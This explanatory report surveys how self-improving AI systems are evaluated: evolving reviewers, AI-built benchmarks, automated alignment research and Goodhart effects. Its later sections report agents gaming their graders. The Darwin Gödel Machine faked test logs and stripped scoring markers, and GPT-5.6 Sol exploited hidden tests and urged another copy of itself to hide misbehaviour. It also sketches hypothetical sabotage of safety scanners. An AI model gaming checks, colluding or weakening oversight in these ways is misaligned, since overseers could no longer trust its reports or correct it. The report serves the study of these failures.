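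The final reviewer was much stricter. On 337 patches that an earlier reviewer had also judged, it accepted 19% of those that failed the tests, down from 85% for its predecessors, but also only 47% of those that passed, down from 89%. A reviewer like this may be good enough to guide a search, but it makes too many errors of both kinds to serve well as the final check on a change.

The anchor for this reviewer was deliberately hard. It paired patches that passed the tests with patches that nearly passed, which met 91% of the test conditions on average. The labels came from tests, so they were more objective than decisions on papers. Even so, most promotions replaced one nearly useless reviewer with another. A higher anchor score shows that an evaluator is better than the last one, but the new one may still be too weak to guide anything.

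### The reviewer that favoured AI-written papers

AI reviewers often prefer AI-written text. The best reviewer from the fixed-evaluator run accepted 45% of human-written papers but between 64% and 86% of AI-written ones, depending on the writer. The anchor couldn't reveal this bias because it contained no papers from the system's own writers.

Iacob and colleagues corrected for it with an adversarial pool. Whenever the software replaced a reviewer, it collected the AI-written papers that the old reviewer had accepted. Later reviewers then earned credit for rejecting them. The new score was

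Q = p₊/2 + p₋/4 + r/4

where p₊ is accuracy on the anchor papers that people had accepted, p₋ is accuracy on those that people had rejected, and r is the share of the pool that the reviewer rejects. A reviewer that rejects everything scores 0.5, and so does one that accepts everything, so neither extreme is a good strategy.

The search then selected a reviewer that accepted 32% of human-written papers and 29–31% of the papers by the system's own writers. But on 100 held-out human-written papers, this reviewer agreed with the past decision 80% of the time, compared with 84% for the reviewer it replaced and 88% for the best reviewer from the fixed-evaluator run.

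The new reviewer approved fewer papers, and most of the drop was in papers that people had accepted. The published rates imply that the old reviewer approved 38 of the 50 accepted papers in the held-out set of 100, while the new one approved only 31. The new reviewer wrongly approved one rejected paper, compared with four for the old one.

Equal acceptance rates may also be the wrong target. They would be fair if the AI-written papers were as good as the human-written ones, which nobody checked. In the pool, every AI-written paper that the old reviewer accepted counts as a mistake, even if it deserved acceptance. If most of the AI-written papers were poor, the new reviewer may still be too lenient towards them.

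The software found the new reviewer, but people noticed the bias, decided what would count as correcting it, and chose the weights in the formula. The correction also changes the guarantee described above, because the pool changes at each replacement and the bound needs an extra term for how far the target has moved.

### What other systems keep fixed

Several other systems from 2026 revise part of their evaluation as they go. They differ mainly in what they leave alone.

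| System | What changes | What stays fixed |
|---|---|---|
| Red Queen Gödel Machine | Agents and AI evaluators | Anchor labels, benchmark tests and scoring software |
| RuHarness | The agent's prompts, tools and memory, and the list of weaknesses to work on | The language model, the task objective and the validation tasks |
| VeriEvolve | The agent's workflow during a run, and the evaluator between runs | The benchmark's own verifier |
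| *Who Grades the Grader?* | Evaluation metrics and agent skills | Ground-truth checks on the metrics |
| Self-modifying Lean agents | The proof workflow and the benchmark | The proof checker and a small trusted program around the agent |

*When the Critic Falls Behind* (Chen, Yan and colleagues, 2026) introduces RuHarness, which revises a rubric, a list of behaviours the agent should get right. In each round, a language model reads the records of failed attempts and proposes new criteria, such as "check that the output file exists before finishing". A judge that doesn't know whether an attempt succeeded then marks whether the agent met each criterion. RuHarness ranks the criteria by how well they separate failures from successes and uses the top ten to guide the next changes to the agent. It keeps a change only if the average score on a separate set of validation tasks rises by more than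 0.05.

The full system averaged 53.7% on held-out tasks in five fields. With the initial rubric frozen, it averaged 44.4%, slightly worse than with no rubric (45.8%) and about the same as the starting agent (44.2%). Chen and colleagues found that the frozen rubric covered fewer and fewer of the agent's current failures as the run went on, so the system kept working on problems the agent had already solved. The held-out sets had between 36 and 100 tasks each. The researchers repeated their main comparisons over three random seeds in two settings, but report no such repeats for the frozen rubric.

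The rubric only diagnoses problems, and the benchmark's fixed grader still decided which changes to keep, so this result supports changing the evaluator less strongly than it appears to. The experiment suggests that fixed advice goes out of date, while a fixed grader remained good enough to select improvements throughout. It also suggests that the content of a diagnosis can matter more than it did in the experiments of Melcer and colleagues, where wrong labels improved prompts about as well as correct ones.

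In *VeriEvolve* (Li, Yuksel and colleagues, 2026), a language model writes the grader for tasks such as reorganising files, where a program can inspect the final result. People can write these programs, but the benchmark's creators reported that experts spent several hours on each task and its verifier. The model instead reads the instruction, invents examples of correct and incorrect results, and writes a program to tell them apart. That program stays fixed while the agent's workflow evolves.

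With the model GLM-5.2, the number of tasks solved rose from 6 to 18 out of 30, and with Claude it rose from 27 to 30, both according to the benchmark's own verifier. These gains came under frozen evaluators. Some of them may come from repeated attempts, since the system was not compared with a simpler search on the same budget.

The AI-written evaluators agreed with the verifier on all 141 of the invented examples, but on only 113 of 122 distinct results that agents later produced. Three of GLM-5.2's 21 apparent successes were false. In one task, the agent had to copy a directory structure and put a placeholder in each empty folder. The evaluator checked only five of the eight empty folders and accepted a result in which the agent had skipped the other three.

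The system repaired this gap by comparing the faulty result with a correct one from Claude, which led to a three-line change in the evaluator. GLM-5.2 then solved the task properly. The same method repaired the evaluators for the other two false successes, but GLM-5.2 still couldn't solve those tasks. Revising evaluators therefore added one solved task to the twelve that GLM-5.2 had gained with fixed evaluators.

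These repairs also depended on the human-written verifier. The researchers never showed its verdicts to the language models, but used them to decide which evaluators were good enough to use and which successes were false. Li and colleagues examined whether disagreement between the two models' results could have replaced the verifier as an alarm. It would have flagged all three false successes, but also 10 of the 18 genuine ones.

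*Who Grades the Grader?* (2026), by Xing Zhang and colleagues, develops evaluation metrics and agent skills together. Iacob and colleagues consider it the closest work to their own and report that it found that checks against ground truth keep the metrics reliable.

Formal mathematics allows a more reliable fixed evaluator. Lean is a programming language in which a computer can check every step of a proof. The system in *Self-Modifying Lean Proof Agents with Verifier-Grounded Benchmark Coevolution* (2026) can rewrite its proof workflow, prompts and tools, and its benchmark changes along with it, while Lean stays fixed. An easier benchmark might raise the agent's scores, but it can't make an invalid proof pass. Because scores on a changing benchmark aren't comparable over time, the researchers also measured progress on a separate, fixed set of problems.

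Few fields have anything like Lean. Iacob and colleagues acknowledge that evaluators can drift if the anchor is weak or biased, and that even a good anchor limits them to distinctions it already makes. Replacing the evaluator removes the old evaluator's limit, but the anchor used to judge the replacements is itself a fixed evaluator, so the regress from the previous section returns.

Iacob and colleagues suggest adding objectives so that the anchor only keeps the evaluator from going astray and is no longer the main target. Their main example so far is the correction for AI-written papers, which people designed. They say they have not yet tested at scale whether a long succession of stricter evaluators keeps producing better agents. In the experiments so far, changing the evaluator helped most clearly in paper writing, where a fixed reviewer ended up accepting everything. People still supplied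 the scoring software and the labels used to decide each replacement of the evaluator.

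## Can AI systems design evaluations and safety methods as well as people?

AI systems could take over some of the evaluation work that people still do, but that work requires three abilities, and a system could be good at one and poor at the others. The first is reproducing a benchmark that people already trust, usually with something cheaper to run. The second is improving a stated safety measure, such as how rarely a model deceives its users. The third is deciding what to measure.

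*EvalResearchBench* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tested whether AI agents can reproduce trusted benchmarks. *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* (Wen, Qiu and colleagues) and *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) tested whether agents can improve a stated measure. In all three studies, people decided what to measure.

| Study | What people chose | What AI agents chose | Measure of success |
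|---|---|---|---|
| EvalResearchBench | 14 target benchmarks | The questions, graders and weights of a new evaluator | Agreement with the targets |
| Weak-to-strong study | The research problem, the data and the score | Training methods | Share of a performance gap recovered |
| Study of ten alignment failures | The failures, the benchmarks and the limits on lost capability | Training methods and data | Share of a safety gap closed |

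### Reproducing benchmarks that people trust

Running a complex benchmark on every new version of a system is slow and expensive, so people often build a smaller substitute. Zhang and colleagues gave nine AI models one attempt each at building one. Each model had three hours, $100 for its own reasoning and $100 for testing questions on other models. It had to produce at least 100 questions, with graders, covering coding, reasoning and "co-work" (professional tasks such as writing documents to detailed instructions).

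While designing the evaluator, the agent could test four models and see their scores on six of the 14 target benchmarks. The researchers then froze the evaluator, ran it on those four models and nine others, and compared its scores with the models' scores on all 14 benchmarks. The nine models and eight benchmarks hidden from the agent served as a held-out test.

The main measure is pairwise agreement, the share of model pairs that the evaluator ranks in the same order as the target. Suppose the target gives models A, B and C scores of 80, 60 and 40, and the new evaluator gives them 70, 75 and 50. The evaluator correctly ranks A and B above C, but it ranks B above A, so it gets two of three pairs right, or 67%. If it had scored A and B equally, that pair would count as half right and agreement would be 83%. An evaluator that gives every model the same score gets 50%.

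An evaluator can get the order right and the scores wrong, so Zhang and colleagues also calculated

Score = 100 × 2 Cov(x, y) / (Var(x) + Var(y) + (x̄ − ȳ)²)

where x stands for the evaluator's scores, y for the target's, and x̄ and ȳ for their averages. If the evaluator gave the three models 90, 70 and 50, its pairwise agreement would be 100%, but its Score would be about 84 because every result is 10 points too high.

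The two best evaluators, designed by xAI's Grok 4.7 and Kimi K3, ordered about 75% of pairs of models the same way the targets do. The highest possible score was 91%, because the targets sometimes rank the same two models in opposite orders. An evaluator with no information would score 50%, so the best agents got about 60% of the way from there to the maximum.

For comparison, people designed a simple sample of 120 questions called Random120. They picked 16 public sources and decided how many questions to take from each, and a program drew the questions at random. The selection used no target scores. Random120 ordered about 68% of pairs correctly. The table compares it with the eight complete AI-built evaluators on the same 12 models.

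| Designer of the evaluator | Pairwise agreement | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.7 | 76.1% | 22.2 |
| Kimi K3 | 74.2% | 17.7 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 69.1% | 21.4 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 68.5% | 20.5 |
| People (Random120) | 68.3% | 13.1 |
| GLM-5.3 | 65.0% | 14.2 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 64.8% | 20.2 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 63.5% | 10.5 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 62.6% | 17.1 |

Seven of the eight AI-built evaluators beat Random120 on Score, but only four beat it on the percentage of pairs ordered correctly, two of them by less than a percentage point. In coding, Random120 ordered 75.3% of pairs correctly, compared with 73.9% for Grok's evaluator.

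Scores are low for everyone, partly because of the targets. On the same six models, the average result was below 1% on one coding target and about 88% on another, so no single coding score could match both. Ranking models correctly also matters more for a self-improving system than matching their exact scores, because the system mainly has to pick the better of two versions. But those two versions are usually a parent and a slightly modified child, and the models in this study differed far more than that. An evaluator that ranks these models fairly well might still be unable to tell whether a child is better than its parent.

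After all their testing, half of the agents in the study ranked models less accurately than Random120, a random draw from sources that people had chosen sensibly. The study doesn't compare the agents with people doing their best, because no human expert had three hours and $200 to build and revise an evaluator, and Random120 took much less effort than that.

### Faults that survived testing

The agents did find and fix some faults. In one trial, a model lost a mark on a memo because it left out a statistic. GPT-6 Astra, which was building the evaluator, noticed that the question had never asked for the statistic and changed the question to ask for it. GLM-5.3 corrected wrong numerical answers in its own marking scheme. When models began scoring close to full marks, Kimi K3 added harder coding problems.

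Other faults remained in the frozen evaluators. Grok's evaluator put 94% of the co-work score on six of its 20 questions. The agent had searched for weights that reproduced the target scores it could see, and it gave most of the weight to questions that all three models it tested had answered correctly. When Zhang and colleagues weighted all questions within a field equally and recalculated from the same answers, Grok's overall Score rose from 22.2 to 37.0, well above any submitted evaluator's, and its ordering of the models hardly changed. The agent's questions were useful, but it lost some of their value by fitting the weights to too few models.

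DeepSeek V4 Pro tended to write questions that a program could mark easily, and some of them gave away the answer, such as one that asked for a letter count and also supplied the required output. Claude Fable 5's evaluator used up its budget after producing 20 of the 39 scores needed, so the researchers left it out of the main ranking. More expensive evaluators weren't more accurate, either. Grok's evaluator cost about $9 to run on the whole set of models, while Claude Fable 5.1's, with about the same number of questions, cost $109.

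GPT-6 Astra's evaluator included eight spreadsheet tasks on which 46 of 96 responses hit the length limit before reaching a final answer. Yet removing these tasks would have cut the evaluator's co-work Score by 32 points. The tasks may have agreed with the targets partly because better models finished within the limit, which isn't the skill the tasks were meant to test. Relying on an evaluator like this would be risky in a field with no trusted benchmark to compare it with.

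The study is weak evidence about which AI model designs the best evaluators, because each model made only one attempt and nobody knows how much a second would have differed. A model's results on the visible targets were also a poor guide to its results on the hidden ones. Claude Fable 5.1's evaluator had the highest Score on the visible targets but came fourth on the hidden ones.

### Improving a stated measure

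Wen and colleagues gave agents the research problem of training a strong model using only a weaker model's labels, as a stand-in for people supervising AI systems more capable than themselves. Each method gets a single score, which is 0 if the strong model does no better than the weaker one and 1 if it does as well as it would have with correct labels.

Two researchers spent seven days tuning four existing methods and reached a score of 0.23. Nine agents running on Claude Opus 4.6 then reached 0.97 in five days, for about $18,000. But the agents could submit answers to the test as often as they liked, so the 0.97 partly reflects choosing whatever happened to do well on that test.

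Performance on new data is better evidence, and the results were mixed. The agents had developed their methods using the task of judging chat responses. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) reports that the best method scored 0.94 on checking mathematics and 0.47 on checking code, though the code score was still about twice the human baseline. The second method scored 0.75 on mathematics but made the model worse at checking code.

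Wen and colleagues also tried one of the agents' methods on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production training system. It gained half a point, which was within the noise. Anthropic's post calls this the agents' most effective method, but according to the technical report it had scored 0.78. The failure therefore doesn't show that the method that scored 0.97 would also have failed. The researchers suspect they applied the method poorly. They also warn that agents tend to exploit peculiarities of the data and models they work with.

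Chen and colleagues made transfer a larger part of their study. They gave agents ten alignment failures, which are behaviours that developers try to train out of a model, and measured each with three to five benchmarks. For each benchmark,

share of gap closed = (new score − old score) / (1 − old score)

so a rise from 0.5 to 0.8 closes 60% of the gap to a perfect score. The overall result is the geometric mean across the benchmarks. With two benchmarks, closing 90% of one gap and 10% of the other counts as 30%, not 50%, so the agents had to improve on all of them. The study first appeared as *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, with these results:

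| Alignment failure | What the model does wrong | Gap closed |
|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking | Exploits a proxy instead of doing what the user wants | 96% |
| Deception | Says something it knows is false when under pressure | 82% |
| Prompt injection | Obeys instructions hidden in data it is processing | 79% |
| Jailbreaks | Complies with a harmful request in disguise | 67% |
| Social bias | Lets a person's demographic group shape what it writes | 60% |
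| Privacy violation | Reveals or uses personal information where it should not | 57% |
| Power seeking | Takes harmful or covert actions for a needless advantage | 41% |
| Hallucination | Makes claims that its source does not support | 40% |
| Concealing uncertainty | Answers confidently when it does not know | 39% |
| Sycophancy | Gives in to a user's mistaken belief | 26% |

Five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 worked on each failure for up to 48 hours. Each agent read earlier research, proposed a training method and wrote a short paper describing it before seeing any results. A separate AI monitor read the code and rejected methods that used benchmark data or copied the behaviour of a stronger model. The agent then trained a small model for about 30 minutes and shared the resulting score with the other agents.

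Most methods were variations on published ones. Of the methods for sycophancy, 98% trained the model on its own non-sycophantic answers. The best method against deception taught the model to give the same answer under pressure as it gave to a neutral question. It also used pairs of prompts that differed only in whether a planted statement was true, so that the model would learn to correct falsehoods rather than contradict whatever it read.

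For all ten failures, the top method beat the untrained model on a benchmark the agents had never seen. The methods also worked on models 1.8 to 4.7 times larger. They nearly always improved results under Petri, a tool in which one AI model invents scenarios to provoke bad behaviour in another. When the agents had only one benchmark to work with, the improvement did not generalise, which fits what Wen and colleagues found about methods tied to their data.

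These methods also lowered the score for following precise instructions for all ten failures, by 9.5 to 12 points for five of them. The methods still passed the capability check because, with only 200 test prompts, it could detect only drops larger than about 11 to 13 points. Any one of the falls could be noise, but if each score were equally likely to rise or fall, all ten would fall together only about once in a thousand times. The ten results aren't fully independent, though, since some share a starting model. In the revised version, Chen and colleagues say the methods "largely" preserve capability, and they removed "reliably" from the title. Anthropic's own summary still describes the fixes as not degrading capabilities.

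### The comparison with 28 researchers

Chen and colleagues also collected 30 ideas from 28 people for seven of the ten failures. They had worked in technical AI safety for 2.5 years on average, and each of the 28 had published on at least one of the failures. They had up to eight hours to develop an idea, and could use AI to search for papers and write up the idea, but the concept had to be their own. The research team then implemented each idea and trained the model with it three times.

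On all seven failures, the agents' best method closed more of the gap than the best human idea, and the agents took an average of 6.4 hours to get ahead. On three of the failures, no human idea both passed the capability check and scored above zero. On the other four, the agents took an average of 8.6 hours to get ahead.

Chen and colleagues do not treat this as a direct comparison, because the people never saw a score and could not revise their ideas. The agents' result is also the best of about 150 noisy scores per failure, so it is biased upwards. Researchers at leading AI companies might have had better ideas with more time and stronger incentives.

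The size of the agents' advantage also depends on which results are compared. For deception, Anthropic reports that the agents closed an average of 85% of the gap across several runs, while six human proposals averaged 20%. This compares the best method from each long search with a typical untested idea. The difference between the best of each was much smaller, with the agents' best method doing 20% better than the best human proposal. Both methods relied on making answers consistent under pressure and differed mainly in the details. Trial and error is good at settling details, so people might have made up much of the remaining difference if they could have run experiments.

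The result is stronger evidence about cost. An agent costs about $4 an hour to run, excluding training hardware, while the researchers paid people $150 an hour. Even if a person with the same feedback would do better per attempt, a company can afford many more attempts by agents.

Giving the agents a human idea to start from did not help either. Thirty runs that each began with one did about as well as 30 runs in which the agents chose their own direction. But all the agents had read the same survey of published research, so this doesn't show that they could manage without human ideas. In a single run on sycophancy without that survey, the share of the gap closed fell from 29.4% to 20.7%. In the earlier study by Wen and colleagues, agents made progress considerably faster when each was assigned a different and deliberately vague direction, but more slowly when they had to follow a fixed workflow.

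In the last experiment, Claude Sonnet 5 chose training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model. After 60 hours, it had closed 65% of the safety gap, compared with 72% for the version Anthropic released. This is an impressive result for about 2,400 training examples, but the score Sonnet 5 was trying to raise and the final result both came from Petri. The early version had also received some alignment training before the experiment. The experiment shows that an AI system can raise a given safety score on a production-scale model, but not that the model became almost as safe as the released one.

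### Deciding what to measure

People chose the ten failures because these were widely studied and plausible in a deployed model. Before accepting a benchmark, they read about 25 of its questions and 25 model responses to check that the answers were right and that the questions provoked the intended behaviour. They also had to decide what counted as the same failure. Lying under pressure and lying when instructed to may need different fixes, and the study's deception benchmarks covered only lying under pressure, so the 82% result may not apply to lying when instructed to.

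In the first version of the paper, Chen and colleagues wrote that an objective benchmark, not a fallible human, determined whether a fix worked. The revised version refers only to evaluations specified in advance. The revised wording is more accurate, because fallible people had chosen and checked the benchmarks. Similarly, people had to notice the bias towards AI-written papers before the Red Queen Gödel Machine could correct it.

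Agents in EvalResearchBench made some decisions about what to test. GPT-6 Astra found that none of its coding questions required tracing how several files interact, so it added eight that did. Removing them later did not change its ranking of models. But the study could reward such judgement only when it brought the evaluator closer to the existing target benchmarks. If an agent had found a serious weakness in those benchmarks and built something better, its results would have looked worse.

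In *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute (2026) argue that choosing measures is among the hardest parts of alignment research to supervise. Researchers can't safely put an advanced AI system in a position to do serious harm and watch what it does, so they have to use proxies, such as honesty tests, and judge how much the results reveal about behaviour that matters. Bowkis and colleagues call this a "fuzzy" task because it has no clear criterion of success and experts may disagree about the answer. They also think human judgement on such tasks is systematically flawed, so matching what people would choose is not a reliable standard for an AI system.

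This makes the ability hard, but not impossible, to test. Chen and colleagues suggest training a model to predict which new failures will appear in the next generation of an AI system, using only what was known about the previous one. Researchers could check its predictions against the failures found in past generations and compare its accuracy with that of human experts. The test would cover only failures that someone had noticed, and people would still have to decide which of them mattered.

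## What goes wrong when a system can influence how it is graded?

A self-improving system keeps the versions that score best, but the score is only a measurable proxy for what people want. The system therefore keeps versions that the evaluator overrates as well as versions that are better. The problem gets worse when the system can affect the tests, the judge or the records that people use to check its work.

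### Why selecting on a score selects its errors

Suppose an evaluator grades 100 candidate versions of a system, and

score = true value + error

where the true value and the error are independent, and each follows a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Variances add, so the scores have a standard deviation of √2, or about 1.41. The highest of 100 normal draws lies on average about 2.5 standard deviations above the mean, so the winner scores about 3.5. Half the variance in the scores comes from error, and so does about half of the winner's score. Its true value is only about 1.8.

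If the error has a standard deviation of 2, the winner scores about 5.6, but its true value is about 1.1 because four-fifths of the score is error. So the noisier evaluator picks a worse candidate and gives it a higher score.

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, give the general rule. When both quantities are normal and average zero, a candidate with score s has an expected true value of

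s × Var(true value) / (Var(true value) + Var(error))

Under this rule, searching harder still finds better candidates, though their scores exaggerate the improvement. With the smaller error, the top-scoring of 10,000 candidates would have a score of about 5.4 and a true value of about 2.7.

This depends on extreme errors being very rare. Suppose one candidate in 1,000 finds a bug that adds 100 points to its score. Among 100 candidates, probably none has found it, and the winner's expected true value is about 1.6. Among 3,000, there is a 95% chance that at least one has. The winner is then the best of the few that found the bug instead of the best of all 3,000, so the larger search lowers its expected true value to about 0.6.

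A distribution is heavy-tailed if extreme values become rare more slowly than under any exponential distribution. With heavy-tailed errors, there is always a rarer and larger error to find. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, prove that if such errors are independent of true value and have a sufficiently heavier tail, selecting for ever higher scores leaves the expected true value no better than average. If the errors are independent and light-tailed enough, and true value has no upper limit, the expected true value keeps rising.

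Kwa and colleagues studied how developers train language models with a reward model, which predicts how people would rate a response. Developers often add a penalty for moving too far from the original model. Even with this penalty, if the reward model's errors are heavy-tailed, a model that differs very little from the original can earn an arbitrarily high reward without being any more useful. Training wouldn't necessarily find such a model, though. The two open reward models that Kwa and colleagues tested looked light-tailed, but the researchers doubt that real errors are independent of true value.

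A benchmark score can't be heavy-tailed in the strict sense because it is capped at 100%. But an exploit that earns a perfect score does similar damage, since no candidate that solves the tasks as intended can score higher.

### When the score rises and quality falls

In 2022, Gao and colleagues measured how this plays out in training. Human ratings were too expensive to collect in the numbers they needed, so a large "gold" reward model stood in for people. They trained smaller reward models on its judgments, optimised a language model against the smaller ones, and tracked the gold model's opinion of the results. The gold score rose at first and then fell, even as the smaller model's score kept rising. When the language model wrote n responses and the smaller reward model picked the best, the gold score R followed

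R = d(α − βd)

Here d is the square root of the KL divergence, which measures how far the selected responses differ from what the language model would normally write. The constants α and β depend on the smaller reward model. The curve peaks at d = α/(2β) and returns to its starting level at d = α/β. Gao and colleagues found this formula using values of n up to 1,000, then used it to predict results for n up to 60,000.

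The gold score's fall is more informative than its rise. Gao and colleagues point out that independent normal errors would have slowed the score's progress without reversing it, so the fall reflects something worse than simple noise. However, the experiment measured disagreement between AI models, and people might have judged the responses differently. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) notes that the same rise and fall appears in training methods that have no separate reward model. It adds that Gao and colleagues found no explicit law for how the amount of preference data affects the curve.

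*Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues, 2026) reports the same pattern outside that artificial set-up, in models trained for clinical counselling and creative writing. The reward model's score rose continuously, but results on outside benchmarks eventually declined. Habits that earned higher scores spread to most responses, and even to the models' written reasoning, which the reward model did not explicitly score.

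The same failure can occur without any training when one model repeatedly revises its work to raise the score another model gives it. The survey *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025) describes research in which the score kept rising over repeated rounds while the true quality of the output fell.

### Measured cases of cheating

The Darwin Gödel Machine, a coding agent that rewrites its own tools, sometimes faked its use of them. *The Darwin Gödel Machine*, an account by Sakana AI, which helped build the agent, describes a fake log of the agent passing unit tests that it had never run. The log then became part of the agent's working context, so the agent carried on as if its code had passed.

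The researchers next asked the system to fix this behaviour, and scored it with a function that checked for special markers of tool use. Many of the resulting changes were real solutions. Others removed the markers, against explicit instructions, and one of these earned a perfect score. The agent could do this without changing the scoring function, because the function relied on information that passed through code the agent could edit. The researchers caught this by reading the system's record of every change. Sakana AI doesn't report how often either behaviour occurred.

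Most of the Darwin Gödel Machine's progress on coding was probably genuine. *Darwin Gödel Machine* reports that the best agent from the SWE-bench run, built with one Claude model, also worked with a newer one, solving 59.5% of tasks compared with 19.0% for the original agent. The best agent from the Polyglot run scored 24.5% on SWE-bench, which it had never seen, up from 20.0%. This gain is much smaller, but exploiting flaws specific to Polyglot would not have produced it.

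Cheating by a more capable model has made one measurement almost unusable. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June to estimate its 50% time horizon. This is the length of task that the model completes half the time, measured by how long a skilled person would need. The test uses more than 100 coding tasks, which take people between a few minutes and a day, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it*.

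METR counts a model as cheating when it exploits bugs in the test environment or uses methods that the task forbids. GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any other public model METR had tested with the same agent software. In one task it hid exploits in its intermediate submissions to reveal information about the hidden tests, and in another it extracted source code that described the expected answer. METR's estimate for the model depends almost entirely on how METR counts these attempts.

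| Treatment of detected cheating | Time horizon | 95% interval | Assumption behind it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5–40 hours | The model could not have solved the task honestly |
| Leave those attempts out | 71 hours | 13–11,400 hours | The remaining attempts are representative |
| Count it as success | Over 270 hours | Not given | An exploit is as good as a solution |

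The highest figure is about 24 times the lowest. Leaving out the cheating attempts removes all the data for several long tasks, the most informative for a model this capable. METR doesn't consider any of the three figures a robust measurement. It judged from other benchmarks and the long-term trend that the model was not far ahead of its competitors.

A person reading METR's report can weigh the three figures, but an automatic selection rule would use whatever score it received. Even a good cheating detector may not prevent a cheating variant from being selected. Suppose 10% of a system's variants cheat, every cheating variant outscores every honest one, and a detector catches 90% of those that cheat. Each variant then has a 1% chance of cheating undetected. In a batch of 100, the chance that at least one cheats undetected and is selected is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%.

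METR has a similar concern that training could teach a model to evade monitoring. It was somewhat reassured by how openly GPT-5.6 Sol misbehaved, because this suggested that OpenAI's monitoring would also catch more serious problems. METR might therefore worry more if a future model showed much less bad behaviour. OpenAI has already reported incidents in which the model tried to tell another copy of itself to conceal evidence of misbehaviour.

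*Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey of the field, offers one possible explanation for cheating like GPT-5.6 Sol's. It describes evidence that models trained on seemingly harmless shortcuts can learn a more general strategy of treating the evaluator as something separate from the task. A system that had learned this strategy might find a new evaluator's weaknesses faster than it found the first one's.

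### Judges that make the same mistakes

Adding a second judge helps only if it catches bad changes that the first one misses. If two judges each miss 10% of bad changes, together they miss 1% when their mistakes are independent, but still 10% when they miss the same changes.

Researchers measure this overlap by comparing how often two models are right or wrong together with how often that would happen by chance:

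k = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

If two judges are each right 90% of the time and their errors are independent, both will be right on 81% of cases and both wrong on 1%, so they will agree on 82%. If they actually agree on 91%, halfway from 82% to 100%, k is 0.5. Both are then wrong on 5.5% of cases, more than five times the rate for independent judges.

*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) refined this measure to also account for the models' confidence and to treat different wrong answers as disagreement. The researchers had nine AI judges mark 39 models' answers to difficult exam questions. The judges had no answer key, but the researchers knew each model's accuracy from a multiple-choice version of the same questions.

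Models acting as judges gave higher marks to models that made mistakes similar to their own. A large Qwen model marked 71% of a smaller Qwen model's answers as correct, but only 67% of a large Llama model's. The Llama model had done better on the multiple-choice version of the test, with 51% correct to the smaller Qwen model's 41%. Some of the general pattern arises because good models resemble good judges. Controlling for accuracy weakened the correlation between similarity and marks, but it remained between 0.35 and 0.65 for every judge.

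Choosing a judge from a different company helps less than one might expect. Across 130 models, Goel and colleagues found that more capable models made more similar mistakes, even when they compared only models from different developers. If this continues, judges could become less independent as people rely on them more. But the models are now old, and the comparison used multiple-choice questions, which may be a poor guide to errors in long coding or research tasks. The researchers also couldn't show that similarity causes the higher marks judges give to models like themselves, since that would require making a model less similar without making it less capable.

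The Red Queen Gödel Machine offers newer but less direct evidence. Its proof grader gave the highest marks to the prover that had evolved alongside it, and one of its reviewers was biased towards AI-written papers. A grader may therefore be biased by a shared history with the system it grades, as well as by a shared model family, because the same pressures may shape both systems when they are produced together.

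### When AI writes the checks on AI

Even an independent judge has to rely on logs, tests and monitoring software. As AI writes more of a company's code, it also writes more of these tools. A fault that one model introduces may then weaken the checks on the next model.

*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett and colleagues, 2026) examines this danger. A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Google DeepMind had argued that its model Gemini 2.5 Pro could not cause severe harm by covertly pursuing its own goals, because it lacked the necessary stealth and awareness of its situation. Six outside reviewers spent about four person-months reviewing the argument.

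They describe how a model could contribute to harm without having those abilities itself. The company uses AI to build safety systems, evaluate them and interpret the results. A model with harmful goals might change a code scanner so that it skips certain files, or slightly lower the pass mark of a safety benchmark. Each change might look reasonable and reduce coverage by only a few percentage points. Months later, the company would test a more capable model against the weakened standard.

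Such losses can compound. If each of ten successive models removed 3% of the remaining coverage, the scanner would end up with about 74% of its original coverage. People may also struggle to notice the loss, because the logs don't show what is missing from them.

Barrett and colleagues rate the plausibility of this kind of deliberate sabotage as low to moderate, but rising. They consider another route, which requires no harmful goals, highly plausible if oversight is weak. As a model builds up a record of good work, people give it more responsibility and check it less. Eventually nobody understands the code well enough to notice when something has gone wrong. Both scenarios are hypothetical, and the reviewers observed neither at Google DeepMind. But they point out that a single bad change can do great damage without any stealth. In 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike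 crashed 8.5 million Windows computers.

Researchers at the University of Oxford and SaferAI describe more mundane ways the same dependence can develop. According to Help Net Security's *What happens to oversight when AI agents write a lab's own code* (2026), an agent usually submits its code with an explanation of what it did and why. Reviewers tend to accept that explanation, which makes their review less independent. The agent's code and tests also accumulate, and reviewers and later agents use them to judge what is normal. If the agent consistently overlooks one kind of fault, its tests may miss that fault too.

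### Are fixed, human-made tests any safer?

Defenders of AI-designed evaluation can reply that tests designed by people also fail. GPT-5.6 Sol found exploits in METR's fixed task suite, and the high estimates went beyond the range that the suite can reliably measure. In the experiments with the Red Queen Gödel Machine, a fixed reviewer ended up accepting every paper. *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (2026) argues that gaming is a structural result of using capable models to optimise proxies. Human laws have the same weakness. *Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society* (2026) studies models that find ways to follow the letter of a rule while defeating its purpose.

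Human authorship offers little protection by itself. Selection works the same way whoever wrote the test, and an AI-written test with smaller errors would pick better candidates. It would also be unfair to compare the known faults of AI-made evaluators with an imaginary human test that has no faults.

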